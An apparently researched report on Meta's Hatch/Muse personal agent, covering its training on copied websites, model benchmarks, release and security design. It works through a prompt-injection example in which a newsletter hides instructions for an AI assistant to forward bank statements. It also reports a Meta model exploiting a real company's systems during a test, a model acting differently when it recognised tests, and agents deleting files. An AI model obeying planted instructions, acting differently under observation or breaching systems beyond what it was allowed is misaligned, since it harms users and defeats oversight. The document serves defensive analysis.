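OpenClaw's sudden success in late January and Steinberger's decision to join OpenAI in February are each at least as good an explanation. Meta was also courting Steinberger when it already owned Manus, which suggests it never meant to rely on Manus alone.

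The order probably made Hatch more important. Until April, Meta could have developed Manus's agent into a product for its billions of users, but by June Meta's own employees were no longer supposed to use it. By then, Manus's engineers had spent months working alongside Meta's. It is unknown whether any of their work remains in Muse.

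## How was Hatch trained, and on whose model?

In the spring of 2026, Hatch reportedly ran on Anthropic's Claude models while Meta tested it on copies of well-known websites. The agent that Meta released on 8 September runs on Muse Spark, which Meta had updated three times since April, largely to improve its coding and agent work. Mann's source named the copied sites, and Meta describes in its Muse Spark documents how it trains its models and tests them on sites of this kind. Together, these accounts give a fairly good idea of how Hatch was probably trained.

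### A food order on a copied website

The Information described the copies as "sandboxed", meaning closed off from the real internet. A useful copy of DoorDash has to respond to what the agent does. If the agent adds a pizza to the cart, the next page must show it there, so the developer builds a working shop rather than a set of saved pages, with its own database of invented restaurants, menus, prices and customers.

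Suppose the task is to order one large vegetarian pizza without olives, have it delivered to the customer's home, and spend no more than $30 including fees. A round of training would typically go like this:

1. The copy starts from a fixed state. The customer's account has a home address, a work address, a pretend payment card and an empty cart.
2. The program gives the model the task and the first page, as a screenshot, as the page's underlying code, or as both.
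3. The model outputs an action, such as a search for pizza or a click on the box that removes olives. The copy responds with a new page, and this repeats until the model stops or reaches a limit.
4. A checking program reads the copy's database. It looks for exactly one order, with the right pizza, the home address and a total of $30 or less. A correct order scores 1. An order sent to the office scores 0, even if the agent's last message reports success.
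5. The developer resets the copy and the model tries again, often many times. A training program then adjusts the model's weights so that the choices made in successful attempts become more likely and those made in failed attempts less likely.

This method, called reinforcement learning, doesn't require anyone to show the model the correct sequence of clicks. Over thousands of different tasks, it strengthens habits that often lead to success, such as checking the address before paying.

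The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports how often a single attempt succeeded during this stage of training, and how often at least one of 16 attempts did. Both figures rose steadily, as did accuracy on tasks that were not part of the training. A model that gets the pizza order right one time in four would succeed at least once in 16 independent attempts about 99% of the time. That is enough for training, but a customer would get the wrong order three times out of four. Meta also subtracted points for long reasoning, because a model that serves billions of people has to be cheap to run.

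Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) describes testing the model on 812 tasks across six self-hosted copies of websites, including a shop and a forum. The model worked through OpenClaw's browser tool, with at most 150 tool calls per task, and a program checked its answers and the final state of the site. Mann's article also mentions testing on the copies as part of Hatch's training, so it is unclear how often Meta used them to adjust a model and how often only to measure one.

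The five named sites would exercise different skills. An agent on DoorDash has to get the order and payment right, while on Etsy it has to choose among one-off items from a vague description. Yelp and Reddit are full of conflicting opinions from strangers, some of whom might plant instructions for agents. Outlook holds private mail, and an agent can't take back an email it has sent.

Building the copies and writing the tasks and checks takes a lot of work. In March Meta created an applied AI engineering group to help build what an internal memo called "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster", according to Fortune (2026). Weiss (2026) reports in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* that some staff found the group's data collection mind-numbing. It is unknown whether this group worked on Hatch.

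### What a copied website cannot teach

A copy of DoorDash can contain only the surprises its developers thought to program, such as a restaurant running out of dough. One of the tests Meta uses, OSWorld 2.0, sends messages that change the goal partway through a task, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) shows the model updating a dinner order after new information arrives. But the real site may change its layout overnight, ask visitors to prove they are human, or ban agents altogether.

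A checking program also tests only for what its author specified. It can confirm the address and the price, but not whether the customer would have paid two dollars more for a better pizza. Mistakes in a copy have no real consequences, so the model learns to be careful with money only if the scoring rewards care.

Meta had Muse Spark 1.1 review samples from its own reinforcement learning, and it flagged cases where more careful answers seemed to score lower than more fluent or compliant ones. Meta treats these comments as leads to investigate because the model may be mistaken.

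Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), which introduces a later and larger model, acknowledges that a personal agent will meet combinations of goals, tools and constraints that training cannot anticipate. Meta compared the larger model with Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks that this stage of training had not targeted. The larger model did better than its scores on the targeted tasks would predict, which Meta attributes to its stronger base model. If Meta is right, adding more copied websites won't be enough to produce a reliable agent.

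### Acting unprompted, handling more information and remembering

DigitalToday listed three abilities that Meta was trying to improve in Hatch. The hardest to score is probably deciding when to act without an instruction. A developer could simulate a week in which a restaurant cancels a booking, a friend changes plans and 200 advertising emails arrive. The agent should respond to the first two and ignore the emails. The scoring has to penalize false alarms as well as missed events, or the model would learn to interrupt the user constantly. People also disagree about what is worth an interruption, and the right answer can't be looked up in a database.

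A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, counted in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Muse Spark 1.1 has a window of one million tokens and can condense earlier work to save space. A large window is of little use if the model loses track of what is in it, so testers hide eight similar passages in a very long text and ask for one of them. On texts of roughly half a million to a million tokens, Muse Spark 1.2 scored 55.5 and version 1.3 scored 98.1, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8.

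The agent relies on saved notes to remember earlier conversations, so a test of this memory has to span more than one conversation. In the pizza example, the customer might mention on Monday that they hate olives, then order on Friday without repeating it. The checking program would then look for a pizza without olives. Meta marketed Muse Wonder's memory across conversations as "Active Memory".

### Did Hatch run on Claude or learn from it?

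Two outlets made different claims when relaying Mann's report on Claude. DigitalToday wrote that Meta was training Hatch "on" Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Android Authority wrote that Hatch "uses" Anthropic's models (*Instagram may soon get an AI personal shopper that actually buys things*, 2026).

An agent that runs on Claude sends each request to Claude and acts on the output. Meta could improve the instructions, tools and memory around the model, but it could not adjust Claude's weights, which Anthropic does not share. Once Meta switched to Muse Spark, the agent would no longer use Claude.

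A developer can also distill Claude, which means saving its answers, or records of its successful food orders, and training a second model to produce similar text. The second model keeps what it has learned even after the developer stops using Claude.

The evidence favours the first reading. Meta reportedly planned to switch to Muse Spark at launch, and a company can switch the model that runs an agent but can't undo past training. Zuckerberg's remark in April that Meta's teams had made prototypes with other companies' models also fits. The timing fits too, because Meta's staff were using the agent from early 2026, and Anthropic published its report on Sonnet 4.6 in February, two months before Muse Spark came out.

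Neither outlet reported that Meta had trained Muse Spark on Claude's output. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists the model's dependencies as "N/A". That is evidence that Muse Spark was not adapted from another model, but it doesn't show whether the training data included text from other models.

This leaves unclear what Meta was "training" in May. While Claude ran Hatch, Meta could not change Claude's weights, which is the last step in the pizza example. It could still use the copied sites to find faults in the surrounding program. It could also use the same tasks and checks to train Muse Spark separately and to tell when it was good enough to take over.

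### Muse Spark in April and July

Wang's team built Muse Spark, code-named Avocado, in nine months, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026). Its first scores were mixed. *Life After Llama* reports that in Meta's tests it led DeepSearchQA, which measures how well an agent finds answers on the web, with 74.8% against 73.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. On a coding index from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, it scored 47, behind GPT-5.4 at 57, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 51.

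Muse Spark was much worse than its rivals at resisting prompt injection. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, reports that 11.7% of attacks in a test called AgentDojo succeeded on the first attempt against Muse Spark, compared with 3.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2.0% for GPT-5.4 and 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. By these figures, a Hatch that ran on Claude that spring was far harder to hijack than one on Muse Spark would have been. Muse Spark also carried out 26.0% of the harmful tasks in another agent test, against 8.2% for Opus 4.6. Meta presented these results as a baseline for future products, because Meta AI could not yet act through outside accounts that users had connected.

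The report also covers catastrophic risks. Meta put the model's chemical and biological capabilities in its "high risk" category before safeguards and judged the risk remaining after them to be "moderate or lower". Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* gives the same risk levels for a mode in which several copies of the model reason in parallel.

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI models, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had observed. Meta then found signs that this affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. A model that recognises a copied website, such as a fake DoorDash, might also act differently on the real one. Apollo's finding also weakens a favourable result in the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*, where Muse Spark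 was less likely than other leading models to choose risky tools in simulated scenarios.

Meta released version 1.1 on 9 July, describing it as a model built for agent tasks. The success rate of AgentDojo attacks fell to 0.7%, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 1.2% for GPT-5.5 and 3.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In scenarios that tempt a model to act against its operators, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 47.7% to 1.1%. Meta tested the model without outside defences and found that it still trailed the best rivals in some cases, such as resisting instructions hidden in files. The released agent adds a separate program, Sentinel, that can block its actions.

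*Meta Sparks A Price War* rates version 1.1 as strong on tool use but roughly second-tier overall. Weiss noted that Meta did not compare the model with the newest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the model trailed them on one coding leaderboard.

### A security test that reached a real company

Version 1.1 was also much better than its predecessor at cybersecurity tasks, solving 92.9% of the challenges in one standard set, up from 65.4%. Meta could no longer rule out a "high" risk in this area before safeguards were applied.

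In early August, The Information reported that a Meta model had exploited a weakness in a real company's systems during a security test. Irregular, the outside firm running the test, had accidentally given the model internet access. Meta confirmed the incident to Osmonbekov (2026) and promised a full account once it had the facts (*Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). The Stack's *Muse Code released in Beta but Meta accused of obscuring comparison* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports that Meta blamed Irregular's test environment. The AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* says only that the model was "reportedly identified" as Muse Spark 1.1.

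Few readers of the July report would have expected this. In two of its harder cybersecurity tests, Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded less than 1% of the time, while GPT-5.5 succeeded 14.8% and 26.0% of the time. A model can evidently fail nearly all of the hardest exercises and still get into a real system whose weakness is easier to exploit.

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, told Osmonbekov she was surprised that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had not been monitoring their models in real time. Irregular's mistake was in the environment, and a copied website could have the same kind of mistake. For example, an agent practising on a copy of Outlook that was accidentally connected to the real service could send real emails. No report links the incident to Hatch or its copied sites.

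### Versions 1.2 and 1.3 and the models that followed

Meta released version 1.2 on 5 August with Muse Code, its first coding agent. Artificial Analysis scored the model 54 on its general index, up from 43 for the April version and 51 for version 1.1, according to OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2*. Claude Opus 5 scored 61, GPT-5.6 Sol 59, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, 57.

Version 1.3 followed on 2 September, six days before Meta released the agent. Meta published these scores for agent tasks, where higher is better:

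| Test | Muse Spark 1.2 | Muse Spark 1.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0: long desktop tasks fully completed (%) | 17.9 | 32.0 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| DeepSearchQA: finding answers on the web | 85.9 | 90.3 | 93.1 | 90.4 |
| AutomationBench: business workflows | 38.2 | 49.6 | 46.7 | 50.3 |
| JobBench: professional tool use | 61.6 | 64.9 | 45.4 | 65.7 |
| Meta's internal test of following instructions | 46.2 | 57.8 | 60.5 | 59.1 |

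By these figures, Meta had roughly caught up with Opus 5 on agent work. OSWorld 2.0 is the closest of these tests to the longer tasks a personal assistant handles, since its median task would take a person about 1.6 hours. Even the best of the four models fully completed fewer than a third of the tasks in that test.

The comparison is somewhat favorable to Meta. The scores for version 1.3 come from its "max" reasoning setting, which Meta had not yet released on 2 September because it was still doing safety tests, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*. Version 1.2 ran at a lower setting, so some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning. Meta also left out Fable and Mythos, which Anthropic updated that same week. Wang told Axios that Meta had not needed to pause any work over safety but had "meaningfully increased" its safety spending.

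Meta introduced Muse Wonder on 12 October. The Information's *Meta Plans to Launch 'Hatch' AI Agent Platform in Coming Weeks* describes internal documents with an October target for a model called Watermelon, which is probably Muse Wonder. Meta planned to offer the model to paying Muse users first and use it to develop specialised models for everyone else. LLM Reference's *Muse Models by AI at Meta* also lists a Muse Spark Open for October, which would fit Zuckerberg's promise of open models.

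Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) then announced Muse Ember on 9 November, a cheap model for tasks that agents repeat often, such as calling tools and reading long documents. Meta estimates that it matches the best score of Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost. The saving matters because an agent may make dozens of tool calls to order one pizza.

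## When did Hatch reach the public?

Meta released Hatch in the United States on 8 September 2026, under the name Muse. Meta employees had used the agent since early that year, and the company had delayed the release to make it more secure. By 7 December, Muse had also launched in Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

### From the AI lab to the rest of Meta

Tarek Sheasha, an engineer and vice-president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave the earliest date. On the day of the release, Sheasha (2026) wrote in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that the team had been working on Muse and using it since early 2026. They had given it their inboxes, their calendars and the ability to run commands on a computer, and had let it work unattended, "which didn't always work out as planned". Sheasha did not give a month or the number of users.

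Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president of AI products, told Reuters that the company had delayed the release in April to make the agent more secure (Paul, 2026, *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*). The agent may have been due out in April, or Meta may have decided in April to postpone a later date. Either way, the delay helps explain why Zuckerberg would not give investors a release date on 29 April.

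The delay made sense for security reasons, because prompt injection worked far more often against the April version of Muse Spark than against the July version. Shah also listed model performance among the agent's minimum requirements, and the April model was still weak at long agentic tasks.

In July, Meta opened Hatch to employees outside the superintelligence lab. This was at most a few weeks after the end of June, the goal for internal testing that Mann reported in *Meta Is Building an AI Agent Called ‘Hatch’*. Business Insider obtained an internal memo about the wider test and published the details in late August. The memo's main point, according to Drecksler (2026) in *Meta is testing Hatch with employees*, was that Hatch had its own computer and could do anything online that its user could, such as filling in forms, buying things and carrying out long research tasks.

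Employees could connect Hatch to their email, calendar and apps such as Spotify, Instagram and OpenTable. They named their agent, set its tone and chose what it should watch for. They could correct its mistakes and expect it to adapt, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Meta Trials Consumer AI Agent for Everyday Online Tasks*. Hatch was supposed to ask for approval before payments, bookings and other sensitive steps. A Meta spokesperson declined to comment.

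The manager who circulated the memo wrote that his agent, which he had named Veda, had found him a dog sitter, bought a Father's Day present and fixed his sleep. Father's Day fell on 21 June in the United States, so Veda had probably bought from a real shop by then, before the July expansion. In May, Mann's source had described Hatch as practising on copies of websites. The manager was promoting the product to colleagues, so his account is better evidence of when people were using Hatch than of how well it worked.

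Some people outside Meta also had access before the release. Sheasha wrote that security researchers had looked for weaknesses through a private bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws. Meta opened it to everyone on 8 September.

By the start of September, Meta was urging its employees to use the agent. Pearl (2026), in *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*, relays a WIRED report that the company was doing this while easing off on "tokenmaxxing", the practice of getting staff to use as much AI as possible. These aims conflict somewhat because an agent that works around the clock uses a lot of tokens.

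### Scheduled tasks in Meta AI

While staff were testing Hatch, Meta gave some of the same abilities to its older chatbot, Meta AI. On 27 July, Carey (2026) reported in *Meta Pushes Its AI Assistant Beyond Chat With Automated Tasks* that users could set up recurring tasks, such as a weekly meal plan or regular news about a type of product. Meta AI could also read a user's calendar and prepare a daily briefing that pointed out clashes. The features ran on Muse Spark 1.1 and launched in selected markets, in the Meta AI app and on its website. Meta said they would come to WhatsApp later.

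Meta AI could also take on longer projects and let the user redirect them halfway through. Meta's examples included a half-marathon training plan, shopping suggestions for a new kitchen, and dates and restaurants for a birthday dinner. Meta AI produced a plan or a list in each case. For the dinner, the user still had to book the restaurant, which Hatch was meant to do as well.

The update let Meta test scheduled tasks with the public at lower risk, since a bad meal plan does much less harm than a bad purchase. It also left the company with two assistants that could read a calendar and prepare a morning summary.

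### Zuckerberg's August essay

Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay on 10 August about what AI could do for ordinary people. He imagined everyone having an all-knowing agent that worked to improve every part of their life, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*. He wrote that everyone would soon have "invention superpowers," and he also envisioned people getting PhD-level tutoring, personal advice on how to live, and the tools to start businesses.

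His main argument was that most other AI labs build for companies, governments and other institutions, so institutions will gain power at the expense of individuals if those labs lead. He wanted advanced AI to be "broadly distributed" and favoured open models that anyone can examine and change. On the same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model that can run on a personal computer.

Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed that open models matter, but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used AI systems designed by Meta. Muse is a good example of this problem because its users depend on Meta for the agent, the model and the computer it runs on. Someone who runs OpenClaw with an open model on their own computer could keep using both if Meta closed down. Muse gives Meta more power over its users, though it may also give them more power over airlines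 and shops.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, objected to the whole project. He pointed to recent cases in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. He called on governments to pause advanced AI development. Fortune (2026) questioned whether people would trust Meta with the family details such an agent needs, given that American regulators had been examining since September 2025 how Meta and six other companies protect children who use chatbots as companions.

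In the essay, Zuckerberg also defended distillation, which means training one model on another's output, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". He was arguing about policy while the American government was promising to crack down on distillation by Chinese companies, and he did not say that Meta had distilled Claude.

### The release on 8 September

In August, The Information reported from internal documents that Meta planned to launch Hatch as soon as the next several weeks. On 2 September, Wang told Axios that the improvements in Muse Spark 1.3 would help with upcoming products such as personal agents. Muse came out on 8 September on iPhones, Android phones and the web, and people could also message it in WhatsApp.

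Muse is almost certainly Hatch. Sheasha explains in a footnote to his article that Hatch is Meta's internal name for Muse in the codebase. Two of the components he describes are the "Hatch daemon", which runs the agent, and "hatch-safety", which checks what goes into and out of the model. The web addresses of the article's images also contain "our-approach-with-hatch", and Reuters reported that Meta's staff knew Muse as Hatch. Sheasha's account shows that the team had been using this same agent since early 2026, so Meta did not reuse the name for a different project after the May reports.

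New users named the agent, chose how it should communicate, and could give it an avatar. They could then connect it to their email, calendars, payment services, health and shopping apps, smart-home devices, Instagram and Facebook. If a service was missing, Muse could write its own connection, as long as the service let outside programs access it.

Meta advertised Muse for small errands and long-term goals. It could send an email, book a trip, fill in a form, or negotiate a lower bill. It could turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a shopping list, suggest a menu for a dinner party, and remember what each guest couldn't eat. It could also adjust a training plan when the user's week changed. Most of this was free, with paid plans for heavier use.

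Employees' experiences were mixed. One found Muse so useful for arranging routes and transport on a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia that they called it "the third participant". Another asked it to watch for tickets that sell out quickly, but it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes.

The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* distinguishes the features available that day from those Meta had only promised. Support for Meta's AI glasses, payment through Shop Pay, and the use of logins stored in the password manager 1Password were still to come. Meta also promised to release Muse Confidential VM, the encrypted version that would prevent Meta itself from seeing a user's data, by the end of the year.

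### Was Muse the first agent "built for everyone"?

In the title of its announcement, Meta called Muse "The World's First Personal AI Agent Built for Everyone". Meta based this claim on ease of use, saying it had designed Muse for billions of people and that nobody needed technical experience to use it. But several other companies already had agents for people who could not program.

The best counterexample is the personal agent that Manus, which Meta used to own, launched on Telegram in February 2026. It needed no software setup. Manus had built a personal agent for non-programmers seven months before Meta released one, although Manus relied on paying subscribers, while Muse is free for most uses.

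OpenAI and Google had far larger audiences than Manus. By early September, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent could complete multi-step tasks on the web, use sites that require a login and repeat jobs on a schedule, according to *ChatGPT Narrows Instinct's Edge*, an analysis by the private-company research firm Sacra. These abilities cover much of what Muse does. Google had connected its own agent, Gemini Spark, to a range of apps, and said its Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users in August, according to Sacra's *Sell Time Savings Before Compliance*. That figure is for the whole app, so it does not show how many people used the agent.

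Instinct, made by a San Francisco start-up, was probably the most similar to Muse, which Sacra names as its most direct competitor. Zeeb (2026), in *Official Instinct Breakdown (2026)*, called it the most talked-about personal AI launch of the summer. Users text or phone it, and it connects to their email, messages, calendar and location. Early users had rebooked travel, cancelled subscriptions and planned a wedding with it, according to the company's Product Hunt listing, *Instinct*. SiliconANGLE's *Consumer-focused AI assistant startup Instinct reportedly raising $250M* (2026) reported in late August that the new funding would value the start-up at $2.5 billion.

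People needed an invitation to use Instinct because the company did not yet have enough computing power for everyone who wanted access. Fintech Brainfood, a newsletter, described Elon Musk's Grok Bot as suited to a slightly more technical audience, who kept running into usage limits. In early September, the newsletter concluded that "Instinct still breaks" and "Grok Bot is still fiddly".

In February, AI.com had used much the same sales pitch as Meta. Before AI.com's Super Bowl advertisement, Invezz (2026) reported that people would be able to get a working agent in about 60 seconds, for free and without technical skill. This is weak evidence against Meta, because Willison found that visitors to the site could only reserve a name.

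Meta's claim is therefore wrong if it means that nobody had offered a personal agent to ordinary people before. Muse was free to start, needed no invitation or technical setup, gave each user a separate computer in the cloud, and worked inside WhatsApp, which many people already used every day. A narrower version of the claim is easier to defend, because no rival clearly offered all of that on 8 September. But people outside the United States could not use Muse.

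### Glasses, the Muse Charm and phone calls

Meta announced more uses for Muse on 23 September at Connect, its annual conference. A few hours earlier, Jane Manchun Wong, who is known for finding unreleased features in apps, had revealed that Meta was testing an option to make Muse the default assistant on its glasses. Siddiqui (2026), in *Meta is working on making Muse its smart glasses assistant*, reported that Muse might replace Meta AI, Meta's other assistant, on the glasses, and might give turn-by-turn directions and identify songs.

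Shanklin (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI agent is coming to its AI glasses*, reported that Meta confirmed at the conference that Muse was coming to the glasses. *Metaの個人AIエージェント「Muse」、AIグラスにも対応へ。Mac操作や買い物、旅行予約もこなす* (2026), from the Japanese technology site CoRRiENTE, reported that this would happen within the next few months, and that Muse would hold spoken conversations in real time and operate a Mac. When Muse launched in Britain two months later, Meta did not list glasses among the ways to use it.

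Zuckerberg also showed the Muse Charm, a small device that hangs from a keychain. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post, called the device a surprise and noted that the Muse app then topped the app stores. Parekh thought Muse was the real story of the conference and still regarded most of the hardware as "Science Projects" for early adopters.

On 12 November Meta began letting paying subscribers use Muse to make phone calls. Muse can schedule appointments, make reservations and wait on hold, according to *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (Bell, 2026). Calls let the agent deal with businesses that have no online booking, and perhaps with some that ban agents from their websites. Instinct already accepted calls from its users, but calling a restaurant is harder because the person who answers has not chosen to talk to an AI agent.

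### Launches in other countries

Canada was the second country to get Muse. It had the agent by 22 October, when CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than ten million people in Canada and the United States had set up accounts. Muse launched in Japan, its first country outside North America, on 23 October. AiSeek's *Meta Launches AI Agent 'Muse' in Japan* (2026) reported that Meta was releasing the agent there gradually and connecting it to major Japanese web services.

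*Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK* (Levytam, 2026) reports that the British launch came on 24 November, with support for local retailers and travel services. The need for these local connections is one reason to expand a country at a time, since an agent that can only order from American shops is not much use elsewhere.

Muse reached the European Union on 7 December, 90 days after the American release. Vegvari (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union*, described it as a rollout across the bloc. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) suggested using the agent to book a ski weekend in the French Alps or to find clothes in Milan that the user had seen in saved Instagram videos. About a billion people live in the places where Muse had launched by then, less than a third of the number who use Meta's apps every day.

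## How does the released agent work?

Meta confines Muse to a closed compartment inside each user's virtual machine and keeps passwords and security software outside that compartment. Every action on the outside world goes through a separate program called Sentinel, which can prompt the user for approval. Sheasha described this design on the day of the release and wrote that the engineers had assumed the agent might be under attack.

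### Why Meta assumed an attack

Sheasha says a strong model is not enough, because any agent will make mistakes and people will sometimes attack it through the data it reads. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, had experienced such a mistake when she gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email and it deleted files from her Mac, according to Axios.

The second problem is prompt injection, which Meta had called "a fundamental, unsolved weakness" of language models ten months before it released Muse. That description comes from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guide for developers about three abilities that are dangerous in combination:

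- reading material from untrustworthy sources, such as email from strangers
- getting at private data or sensitive systems
- changing things or communicating with the outside world

Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these in one session. If a job needs all three, the agent should not work on its own, and a person or some other reliable check has to approve what it does.

A personal assistant needs all three. If Meta let Muse read email only from close friends, it would miss a hotel's message about a cancelled room. Without access to private data, it could not plan around someone's calendar, and if it could not send anything, it would be just a chatbot. So under Meta's own rule, Muse needs supervision. If an attacker might control the agent, the supervision must also run where the agent cannot change it.

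Suppose a user has connected an email account and asked Muse to summarize new messages every morning. The mailbox holds a year of bank statements. A message arrives that looks like a newsletter but contains hidden instructions for any AI assistant to forward the bank statements to a certain address. Meta discusses a very similar attack in its guide. Several parts of Muse should stop the attack in this example, though each can fail.

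### One machine for each user

Each virtual machine is a Linux computer with its own browser and enough power for Muse to write and run programs. It can also run scheduled jobs and several subagents, each of which handles part of a task. The machine stores the user's files and the data and credentials for every service the user connects. The phone app and the website connect to it directly.

Meta's language model runs outside the machine, so Muse sends it any text it has to process. The newsletter and its hidden instruction therefore go to the model, which sends back a response. Meta also collects limited technical data about how the system is working.

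The newsletter can still arrive and Muse can still read it, but the separate machine should confine the damage to one person, because a hijacked agent has no route to anyone else's machine. An attacker who wants a thousand people's bank statements has to hijack a thousand agents, which is less of an obstacle than it sounds because emailing a thousand people costs almost nothing.

The separation also has to protect Meta from its users. Anyone with an account gets a virtual machine on Meta's servers that can run programs, and some users will try to break out of it. Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that Meta's engineers found several flaws in the weeks before the release. At least one could have let an ordinary user break out of the virtual machine and read sensitive internal databases. Several of the flaws were in the Linux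 software that Meta uses to run the virtual machines, and at least one was related to a weakness that became known in July.

The problem reached Zuckerberg, and security teams worked nights and weekends to fix it. In an internal post on 18 September, three Meta executives wrote that the work had begun on 27 August, after "a sudden spike" in reported escapes, and had lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends". Muse came out less than two weeks after the work began, so some of the work probably continued after the release. The teams reduced the number of internal systems the agents could reach and restricted the network addresses they could contact.

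An anonymous Meta source told Koebler that the company had rushed out "half-baked protections" to avoid delaying the release, and that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. The executives confirmed the repairs in their post, but the judgement of their quality comes from that one source. Koebler notes that a security push like this is not necessarily unusual before a major launch. Meta's spokesperson said the company was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private.

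### The compartment inside the machine

The agent has restricted access to its virtual machine. Sheasha describes "two isolated security domains on one box". One is a closed compartment for the agent, its tools and the user's working files. The other holds the security services and more sensitive data.

The compartment is a container, which is a lighter form of separation than a virtual machine. Programs in a container use the same kernel as the rest of the computer, meaning the core of the operating system, but they have their own set of files and cannot normally see anything else. Meta added several restrictions:

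- On Linux, the administrator account is called root and can normally do anything. Muse can have root powers inside the compartment, for instance to install software, but the rest of the machine treats it as an ordinary account without special rights.
- The agent cannot inspect the memory of programs outside the compartment, where passwords might appear, or change the machine's network settings.
- Meta blocks some kinds of request to the kernel. One is io_uring, a fast way of reading and writing data that has had a long series of security flaws.

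If the newsletter's hidden text takes control of Muse, the attacker can in effect run commands inside the compartment. The attacker should not be able to switch off the security services, which run outside it. But the compartment contains a lot of valuable data. If Muse has saved the bank statements there to summarise them, the attacker can find them without breaking out.

In *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem*, James (2026), a user, describes asking Muse to archive every file it could see and send the archive to Google Drive. Muse did so. The archive unpacked to 6.8 gigabytes and included the agent's memory files, Meta's internal documentation and records of 113 subagents.

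James did not break out of the compartment, and the files support Meta's description of it. They include scripts that start the compartment with the same Linux tool Sheasha names. The files also show that Muse processes videos, which can carry attacks on the software that opens them, in another compartment without network access. That compartment uses a sandboxing tool that came with a copy of OpenAI's Codex, but James found no sign that Muse uses Codex itself.

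Whether the export was a security failure is debatable. A user asked for files from a computer that Meta describes as the user's own, and the agent delivered them to that user's account. James was concerned that someone could extract internal and sensitive material through an ordinary conversation. An attacker who hijacked the agent would make much the same request, but have the files sent elsewhere.

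### The classifiers

Meta runs a service called hatch-safety that inspects what the agent sends to the language model and what comes back. It uses classifiers and other models to look for prompt injection and for severe dangers from advanced AI. A classifier is a program that sorts its input into categories, such as "probably an attack" and "probably harmless". The service runs outside the compartment, so a hijacked agent should not be able to turn it off.

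The classifiers can catch the newsletter at two points. The first is when Muse sends the text to the model, because a newsletter has no good reason to contain instructions for an AI assistant. The second is when the model responds, because a request to email a year of bank statements to a stranger should look odd when the user asked for a summary.

An attacker can reword the hidden text until it looks less like an attack, and some honest messages look suspicious. An accountant might write, "Please send me your bank statements for the year," which is nearly what an attacker would ask for. If Meta makes the classifiers strict enough to catch every disguised attack, they will also block the accountant's message and stop Muse from helping with taxes.

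The language model may also ignore the instruction. Meta trained it to be aware of prompt injection and to keep following the user's instructions through long tasks. In the AgentDojo test, 0.7% of attacks on Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded. At that rate, a newsletter containing an attack and sent to 100,000 Muse users would hijack about 700 agents. The real figure could be much lower, since Meta has improved the model and the test did not include the classifiers or Sentinel. It could also be higher, because real attackers can keep adjusting their text until an attack succeeds.

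### Passwords the agent can use but not read

Muse often needs to log in to a service, but Meta hides the user's passwords and payment details from the agent, including passwords the user types into Muse's browser. Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi reports that the system uses surrogate tokens, or stand-ins for the real credentials. In a typical design of this kind, the agent puts the stand-in into its request, and a separate service replaces it with the real password before the request reaches its destination. Muse's payments similarly use card numbers that work for only one purchase.

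If the newsletter contained a request for the user's email password instead of the bank statements, Muse would have no password to send. A stolen password can be worse than a stolen document because the thief could log in from another computer and read new mail for months, even after the user had stopped using Muse.

It does not protect the bank statements, though, because an attacker who controls Muse doesn't need the password as long as Muse can open the mailbox and send the messages itself.

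James's archive contained SSH keys, which a program can use to log in to another computer. James did not establish whether the keys worked or what they might give access to. They may have been harmless, but Meta expects attackers to reach this compartment, so it should not hold working keys to anything important.

### How Sentinel decides

Sentinel runs on the user's virtual machine, outside the agent's compartment, and nothing Muse does should reach the internet without Sentinel's approval. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026), the main test is whether an existing permission covers the action. If none does, Sentinel sends the user a notification asking for permission. It can also block an action outright.

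The result for the bank statements therefore depends heavily on what the user has already allowed:

| What the user has allowed | What Sentinel should do when Muse tries to send the statements |
|---|---|
| Muse may read email but not send it | Block the message |
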